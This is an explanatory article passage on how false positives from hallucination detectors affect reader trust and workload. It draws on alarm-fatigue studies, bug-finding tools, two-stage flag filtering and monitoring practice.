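A high rate of dismissed alerts doesn't prove fatigue, because dismissing a false alert is the right response. Researchers also need to know how many of the dismissed alerts were correct and whether staff had noticed the danger without them. A product team would have the same problem if it judged its hallucination detector by how often users clicked on flags, because a fall in clicks could mean that users had stopped caring or that they had learned to recognise which flags were false.

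One experiment with a language-model agent gives indirect evidence that fewer, more selective interruptions can help. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 450 people used an agent that wrote messages for them in a group chat. One version asked for approval before sending every message, another asked only when a second model detected information that might be sensitive, and a third never asked.

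People whose agent asked only about possible leaks trusted it more than those whose agent always asked, and they were better at identifying leaks despite having fewer chances to intervene. The researchers attribute the higher trust to a greater sense of control, though the results are also consistent with constant requests dulling people's attention. The study didn't vary how often the detector was wrong, so the result is more about unnecessary requests than false alarms.

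### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

An alarm system gives people information even when it is silent. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Joachim Meyer suggested distinguishing two responses to such systems. *Compliance* is acting on an alarm, and *reliance* is taking the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well. Research on chatbots uses "reliance" more broadly, to mean any use of the output.

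In principle, false positives should affect only how people respond to flags. If the false positive rate of the detector that catches 80% of hallucinations rises from 5% to 20% at a base rate of 2%, its precision falls from 25% to 7.5%, but the share of unflagged answers that are wrong only rises from 0.4% to 0.5%. A reader who knew these figures would have good reason to take flags less seriously, but almost no reason to check unflagged text more carefully.

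Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. They had 32 students steer a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in half of the 80 main trials, and the students had to press a key when it did. Some students had no alarm to help them, while the others heard one that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Both imperfect alarms were right in 60% of trials.

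| Alarm | Correct alarms | False alarms | Misses | Average response to a real failure with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 seconds |
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 seconds (no alarm) |

Students with frequent false alarms took about four times as long to respond to real alarms as those with the perfect alarm. They also detected failures less accurately than students with no alarm. They confirmed 93% of the real alarms, so they weren't ignoring them. Dixon and colleagues think the delay came from checking the gauge each time. Even so, the students wrongly agreed with 35% of the false alarms.

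False alarms also affected how students behaved when the alarm was silent. Silence always meant the gauge was safe in this group, so the students could have given the joystick their full attention. But they steered worse during silent periods than students with the perfect alarm, which suggests they kept looking at the gauge. Frequent misses had a more limited effect, making students watch the gauge more without slowing their response to alarms.

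Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons why false alarms had the wider effect. The sounds may have distracted the students. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so the students may have concluded that the whole system was unreliable. Or they may have looked at the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm faster. The researchers didn't ask about trust, so the experiment can't confirm the second explanation.

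Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had earlier tracked people's eyes as they flew a simulated drone with a fault-warning system (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*). According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms made people look more at the instruments the alarm was based on and less at their other tasks. False alarms can therefore take up attention as well as exhaust it. If readers responded similarly to flags on text, they would check more of it themselves, which would catch some of the errors the detector missed but take them time.

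The students' experience was very different from reading chatbot answers. Their alarm sounded in 80% of the safe trials, and they saw after every trial whether they had responded correctly. The researchers had also told them which kind of error to expect. Their behaviour therefore shows how people use an alarm they know to be poor, not how trust declines as they discover its faults. Still, a reader with a deadline faces a similar conflict between checking flags and finishing other work.

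### Studies that found no cry-wolf effect

Air traffic control is a good real-world test, because controllers see many alerts and missing one can be fatal. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar data around 497 alerts from five control centres, which warned that two aircraft might come too close. Of these alerts, 47% were false.

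Air traffic controllers at centres with more false alerts didn't ignore more real alerts or respond to them later, which is evidence against a cry-wolf effect. Aircraft at those centres didn't come too close more often either. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

This last finding probably explains much of the result. Controllers watch the aircraft themselves, so they can check an alert at a glance and often don't need it. A reader who doesn't know whether a court case exists can't check a warning that way. The comparison also covers only five centres, which could differ in traffic and working practices as well as in false alerts. The journal version of the study, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), contrasts air traffic control with health care, where the researchers say false alarms do cause cry-wolf behaviour.

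*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* shows why a lack of response is hard to interpret. Controllers didn't respond to most of the alerts it examined, but many of these alerts were very brief, and a controller may already have dealt with the problem. Treating every unanswered alert as ignored would make the controllers seem much less attentive than they were.

Driving studies disagree about whether false alarms make people ignore warnings. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) lists simulator studies in which drivers followed warnings less when false alarms were common, and others in which the false alarm rate made little difference. In one of these studies, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a critical event. In the 2026 paper's own experiment with false alarms,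 participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low, so false alarms can't be the whole reason.

Some false alarms may be acceptable if they reduce misses. Wickens and Colcombe tested alerts about nearby aircraft in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007). A system with four false alarms for every miss improved performance, while systems prone to misses worsened it. The detector in the 2% example produces about 12 false positives for every miss, three times that ratio, so this result provides only limited support for using it.

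### People who keep following false alarms

False positives can also do harm because people continue to believe them. In Meyer's 2001 experiment, participants only partly learned to adjust their responses to how informative the warnings were, and they kept responding to worthless warnings until the end. Such warnings were hardest to ignore when the display combined them with the information participants had to judge. Meyer didn't test text, but a highlight inside a sentence may likewise be harder to ignore than a small mark beside the answer.

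Experiments on cancer screening suggest the same thing. Cancers are rare in screening images, as hallucinations are in good chatbots' answers, and software can mark suspicious areas for the person reading the image. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants reported more cancers that weren't there when the software marked the wrong place than when it marked nothing. Some of them believed the false marks instead of learning to ignore the software.

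People also trusted the software when it found nothing. In *The message matters*, each image could come with a message saying whether to recall the patient for further tests. Participants missed more cancers when the message was "No Recall". Telling people that software found no problem may persuade them more than saying nothing, so a chatbot that labels unflagged answers as "verified" could make readers miss more hallucinations than one that leaves them unmarked.

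These results make it less clear that false positives steadily destroy trust. A reader may reject a correct answer because of one false flag, then ignore the next flag because earlier ones were false. Average trust could stay the same while both mistakes become more common. A study could detect this by measuring how people respond to correct and false flags separately, but not by asking a single question about trust.

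### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms did more damage than misses, but misses can do more damage when people judge a system instead of working with it. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025), 33 participants viewed sequences of ten images of people near railway tracks. Red highlights marked where an AI system had supposedly detected someone. Some people were not highlighted, and some highlights covered objects such as safety vests or posters. Participants rated how well the system had done its job from 0 to 100.

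They gave perfect detection an average of 95, sequences with false alarms 79 and sequences with misses 65. The gap was partly due to danger, because some of the people the system missed were on the tracks, while nearly all the false alarms were beside them. Müller therefore compared only errors beside the tracks:

| Distance from the train | Rating with a miss | Rating with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
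| Less than 40 metres | 68.5 | 77.8 |
| 40 to 80 metres | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| More than 80 metres | 80.1 | 81.8 |

Misses got significantly lower ratings than false alarms only close to the train. Participants judged errors by their possible consequences, although Müller had told them that the system couldn't assess danger. Readers might similarly resent a missed error in a drug dose much more than a false flag, but mind both equally in a text about a film.

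False alarms also lowered ratings less when the system was already making mistakes. On their own, they lowered ratings by 16 points. In a further experiment with 33 other people, adding false alarms to sequences with misses lowered ratings by only 6 points, from 71.5 to 65.1. False positives may therefore reduce trust less in a detector that already misses many hallucinations, although a comparison between two groups of people is only approximate.

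Müller's participants gave the whole sequence a lower rating than the average they gave its ten images. With false alarms, they rated the sequence 79 and the images 84 on average. Occasional errors apparently affected the overall rating more than their number would suggest. If readers judge text in the same way, one obviously false flag in a long answer could spoil their opinion of the detector.

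The experiment measured opinions of a system whose errors were easy to see, because the original image appeared beside the highlighted one. Participants didn't have to act on the highlights, so they lost no time to false alarms. Müller also cites 2025 research by Huegli and colleagues in which a detector's mistakes reduced people's performance but not their trust in it. A team that asked users only about trust could therefore overlook the harm from its detector's false positives.

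Trust also depends on how noticeable each error is. In an earlier study that Müller cites, Madhavan and colleagues found that false alarms and misses reduced trust by similar amounts when both were easy to recognise. In Dixon and colleagues' study, the students could notice a false alarm at once but might not discover a miss until the end of the trial.

### How often a reader would notice a false positive

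With generated text, the gap between how easily people notice false positives and how easily they notice misses is probably wider. Readers tend to check a flagged claim and find out if the flag was wrong. When the detector misses a hallucination, nothing prompts them to check, so they discover it only if they already know the answer, happen to look it up or suffer the consequences.

Suppose someone reads 20 answers a day from the chatbot in the 2% example. They will see about one false positive a day and one correct flag every three days. The detector will miss a hallucination about once every 12 days. Even if the reader noticed every miss, they would see 12 times as many false positives as misses, so their opinion of the detector would depend mainly on the false positives.

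Readers would learn slowly, however, if checking took effort. A reader who checked a quarter of the flags would need about a month to check ten, and would typically find two or three of them right. The students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment saw 32 false alarms in 40 minutes of trials and learned the outcome of each immediately. A cry-wolf effect that appears within an hour in the laboratory could take months to develop among chatbot users, or might never develop if they rarely check.

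Readers are also likely to check flags on claims that surprise them and dismiss flags on claims they believe. This saves time if their beliefs are usually right. But a reader who believes a common misconception would mistake a correct flag on it for a false positive and lose trust in the detector.

An experiment on generated text would therefore have to last long enough for readers to see many flags, and record which ones they check. It could vary only the false positive rate between readers, keeping the detection rate and base rate fixed, and compare how they respond to correct flags at the beginning and the end. Asking readers separately how much they trust the detector and the chatbot would show which one they blame.

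## What makes a false positive less costly?

A second check can remove some false positives before anyone sees them, and showing evidence with each flag can help readers dismiss the rest quickly. Neither remedy needs a better detector score. Researchers have run some tests of second checks on generated text, but support for showing evidence comes mostly from experiments with alarms and experience with bug-finding software.

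### A second check before anything appears

HaluGate (2025) uses one model to filter another's flags. It comes from vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, and compares an answer with data that the answering model has looked up. In vLLM's example, the model receives the correct dates and height for the Eiffel Tower, 1887–1889 and 330 metres, but gives the date as 1950 and the height as 500 metres. The check has three steps:

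1. A small model reads the user's request and decides whether the answer needs fact-checking. It skips requests for poems, for example, where a flag about unsupported claims would make no sense.
2. A detector scores each token in the answer. The software marks tokens that score above 0.8 by default and joins neighbouring ones into spans.
3. Another model compares each marked span with the data. The software drops the flag if the data support the span, and otherwise labels the span as contradicted or unsupported.

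According to vLLM, the detector in step 2 misses nearly half of hallucinations when used alone, and a third of its flags are false. vLLM doesn't report precision for the whole process, so it is unclear how many false flags the filter in step 3 removes. The filter also can't recover hallucinations that the detector missed. The detector's F1 of 59% implies that it catches about 53% of hallucinations, so even a perfect filter would raise F1 only to about 69%.

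If the two stages make errors independently, their rates multiply. With detection rates D₁ and D₂ and false positive rates F₁ and F₂, the combined detection rate is D₁ × D₂ and the combined false positive rate is F₁ × F₂. Take the earlier example of 10,000 answers, a 2% base rate, a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. Suppose a second model confirms 90% of the real hallucinations it receives. The result depends on how many of the false positives it also confirms:

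| Check | Hits | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| Second model confirms 10% of false positives | 144 | 49 | 75% |
| Second model confirms 50% of false positives | 144 | 245 | 37% |
| Second model confirms all false positives | 144 | 490 | 23% |

Suppose the second model would wrongly flag 10% of correct answers chosen at random. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, the 75% row applies. If both models tend to flag the same correct answers, the second will confirm more of the false positives, and in the worst case the filter removes only hits. Correlation can also help, because the second model discards fewer hits if both models detect the same hallucinations. The second model runs on only 650 of the 10,000 answers, so a team can use a slower and more accurate model for this stage.

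*Agentic Security* (2026) makes a similar calculation for software that searches for security holes, where a second stage raises precision from 14% to 57%. It warns that models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs, and recommends a second stage that comes from another provider, uses another kind of evidence, or applies a fixed rule. The two-stage reference checker by Kim and colleagues fits this advice because its first stage searches databases. HaluGate's detector and filter are trained differently, but both build on the same open model, ModernBERT, so some of their errors may coincide.

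Results from medical question answering suggest that second checks are useful but fallible. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, a manual audit found that only 284 of the detector's 606 flags (47%) marked real hallucinations. A second language model reviewed 906 of the first model's decisions and agreed with 74% of them (Cohen's kappa was 0.505, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The second model would have changed many decisions, but these agreement figures don't show which model was right.

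*MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. A judge model flagged 31 test answers as dangerous. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from another family, re-examined them and confirmed about 21 flags, rejected about four and rated the rest borderline. One of the rejected flags was on an answer that gave standard first aid for a choking child. No clinician had reviewed these second verdicts, so the second model's error rate is unknown.

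Filtering flags is especially important if software rewrites flagged text automatically. The cardiology system's corrections reduced errors overall, but the correction step introduced 35% of the errors that remained in the final answers.

### Graded warnings

A *likelihood alarm* has several levels, such as "possible" and "probable", which tell people how likely the alarm is to be right. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) tested such alarms with 44 students running a simulated chemical plant. Software checked 100 containers, of which 30 were faulty, and the students decided which to repair while doing another task. They couldn't inspect the containers, but they knew the precision of each level.

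| System | Alert | Number | Precision | Students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain alarm | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-stage alarm | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three-stage alarm | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four-stage alarm | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Four-stage alarm | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Four-stage alarm | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

All three systems gave alerts for the same number of containers, but the students made fewer wrong decisions with graded alarms. Based on the counts, they made about 22 needless repairs with the plain alarm, 11 with three stages and 9 with four. The number of faulty containers they failed to repair did not differ significantly between the systems.

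Students with the four-stage alarm ignored almost every yellow alert, so a plain alarm with a higher threshold might have worked as well. *Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) tested such an alarm. People using it left fewer faults unrepaired than people using any of the other systems, even though the alarm missed more faults. About 69% of its alerts were correct, and participants acted on all of its alerts instead of ignoring some of the correct ones.

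Unlike the students, readers of generated text can often look something up. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015) describe access to information for checking alarms as another remedy for ignored alarms. When people in the same simulated plant could inspect a container before deciding on a repair, they checked 92% of plain alarms. With inspection available, graded alarms no longer improved their repair decisions but left them more time for their other task.

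Extra alarm levels can also make decisions worse. Zhou had 18 students search X-ray images of baggage for weapons (*Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, 2026). With graded alarms from software that was right 90% of the time, students were worse at telling dangerous bags from safe ones than they were with plain alarms, and worse than the software alone. Only six students used software that accurate, so the result is tentative.

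No one seems to have run a comparable test of graded flags on generated text. About 30% of the containers and bags in these experiments were faulty, so even the weaker alerts were often right. At a 2% base rate, the 650 flags in the earlier example might divide into 100 strong flags, 80 of them correct, and 550 weak flags, of which only 80 (about 15%) would be correct. The weak flags might be worth showing for drug doses, but for film recommendations it would be simpler to raise the threshold to exclude them.

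### Evidence beside the flag

A flag that shows the conflicting passage can save the reader a search. If each false positive takes a minute to dismiss, the 490 in the example take readers about eight hours in total. If showing the passage cuts this to ten seconds each, the total falls to less than an hour and a half. By the earlier cost rule, quicker checks also justify a lower threshold.

In interviews by Warren and colleagues, participants preferred excerpts from a source to a bare link because excerpts made claims easier to check. One said they probably wouldn't check a source if they were in a rush. Warren and colleagues also cite research in which people often left linked sources unopened, and other work in which evidence in a dropdown increased engagement. These findings concern sources for answers in general, and nobody seems to have measured how much faster readers dismiss a false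 flag when they can see the evidence for it.

The cardiology audit suggests which false positives would be easier to recognise if the flag came with evidence. Of the 322 flags that did not mark real hallucinations, 50 came from differences between sources and 37 from differences between versions of a guideline. A doctor who saw the guideline's title and year beside the flag could probably recognise many of these 87. The other 235 were the checking model's mistakes. Showing the retrieved passage would expose a misreading, but could mislead the doctor if it was the wrong passage.

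### "Not found in the source" instead of "false"

Rewording a flag can make it accurate without changing the score. In the earlier Canberra example, the extra detail about parliament is true, so labelling it "false" would be a mistake, but "not found in the source" would be correct. A reference checker can report "no match in these databases" instead of calling a paper invented.

HaluGate already separates contradicted text from unsupported text. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), a paper on the software that includes HaluGate, treats the first as a definite hallucination and the second as a potential one. Milder wording doesn't help if the information is in the source and the software failed to detect it. It may also lead readers to ignore real errors. There seems to be no experiment comparing the two wordings on generated text.

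Some apparent false positives are correct flags that users have misunderstood. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes an example from a tool that looks for mistakes in code without running it. One check warned programmers who passed too many values to a text-formatting function. About once a week, someone reported the warning as a mistake, but it was right every time. The reports stopped after the team changed the message to explain that the function accepted only the placeholder %s.

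### How many false positives programmers tolerate

Google limits false positives in its code checks according to how much a warning interrupts developers. A check that prevents code from compiling must have no false positives, while one that comments on code under review may have up to 10%. These limits apply to *effective false positives*, which are warnings that developers don't act on. A correct warning that nobody understands therefore counts as a false positive, but an incorrect warning that prompts a useful change does not.

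Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, in *Tricorder* (2015), describe how Google enforces the limit for code reviews. Programmers can click "Not useful", "Please fix" or "Apply fix" on each warning, and Google calculates:

not-useful rate = Not useful / (Not useful + Please fix + Apply fix)

A check whose rate reaches 10% goes on probation, and its author has to show progress. Above 25%, Google may switch it off. The rate for the whole system was typically about 5%, and the most successful checks had rates of 0% to 3%.

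In 2011, Google stopped showing warnings from an earlier tool, FindBugs, in code reviews, partly because effective false positives had made developers lose confidence in it. Many of its warnings were correct but unimportant. During a company-wide effort in 2009, engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%.

Coverity sells a bug-finding tool to other companies. When more than about 30% of the tool's reports were false, customers ignored it and overlooked real bugs. They also dismissed complicated but correct reports as false, which lowered their trust further. The company aimed to keep false reports below 20% in its established checks. The first few reports mattered most, because customers could reject the tool if those were wrong.

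Hallucination detectors would need very low false positive rates to meet these limits. At a base rate of 2% and a detection rate of 80%, keeping wrong flags below 30% of all flags requires a false positive rate below 0.7%. A 20% limit requires about 0.4%, and a 10% limit about 0.2%. In the peer-review test described earlier, only Claude Opus 4.7 came close, at 0.3%.

Readers of generated text may tolerate more or fewer false flags than programmers. Programmers can check a flag against the code in front of them and often get a suggested fix, whereas readers may have to search for a source. Tests and colleagues can catch a bug that the checker misses, but a patient who follows a wrong dose may have no such protection and might accept more false flags. Google could also turn off a noisy check and keep the rest, which is harder with a detector that produces a single score. The limits come from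 company policy and experience, not from experiments that varied the false positive rate.

Google's experience is also an argument against graded flags. Sadowski and colleagues removed severity ratings from Tricorder and tried to show only important warnings. Complaints about unwanted results fell, and developers started reporting faulty checks instead of hiding the warnings.

### What to monitor once flags are live

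The share of flags that users dismiss is easy to collect but hard to interpret. In these two invented products, users dismiss 800 of 1,000 flags:

| Product | Correct flags dismissed | False flags dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 of 250 (20%) | 750 of 750 (100%) |
| B | 560 of 700 (80%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |

Product A has a poor detector and attentive users. Product B has a better detector, but its users dismiss correct and false flags equally often, as people might with alert fatigue. Raising the threshold would help A, but could make B miss more hallucinations without making its users more attentive.

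To tell the two apart, a team needs someone to check a random sample of flags without knowing how users responded to them. The sample should include flags that users accepted, because people also believe false ones. The team can then estimate the detector's precision and how often users dismiss correct and false flags. If users dismiss many correct flags, the team can ask them why, since they may have misread the wording or already known about the error.

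The timing of a rise in the not-useful rate can also help identify its cause. The rate for one Tricorder check rose sharply after a programming error in week 24, and the developer traced the cause from bug reports and click records. A sudden rise for one kind of flag suggests a fault in the detector or a change in the text. A gradual rise across all kinds, while precision in the checked sample stays the same, suggests that users are paying less attention. Dismissing flags without opening the evidence also suggests inattention, although an expert may recognise a false flag immediately.

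Teams should also count the flags that users neither accept nor dismiss. Tricorder, Google's code analysis platform, produced an average of 93,000 findings a day, but only 716 "Please fix" clicks and 48 "Not useful" clicks. Most findings were on unchanged lines of code and stayed hidden by default, and Google couldn't measure how many of the others developers had seen. Sadowski and colleagues add that developers may ignore a warning instead of clicking "Not useful", or fix the problem in their own editor. The dismissal rate can therefore be low even when many flags go unread.

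Someone also has to check unflagged text, because users' reactions to flags provide no information about hallucinations that the detector missed. In the cardiology study, an expert reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the software's verdicts. The estimated error rate among accepted claims was 3.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. A sample of that size can reveal a serious problem, but not a small change from month to month.

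If a product has a second check, the flags it removes are a good place to look for missed hallucinations. In the example where the second model confirms 10% of false positives, it removes 457 flags, of which 16 (3.5%) were on real hallucinations. Among the answers that the first detector passed, 0.4% contain hallucinations. A reviewer would therefore find about eight times as many misses per answer among the removed flags, but would still have to sample the answers that the first detector passed, because they contain 40 of the 56 misses.
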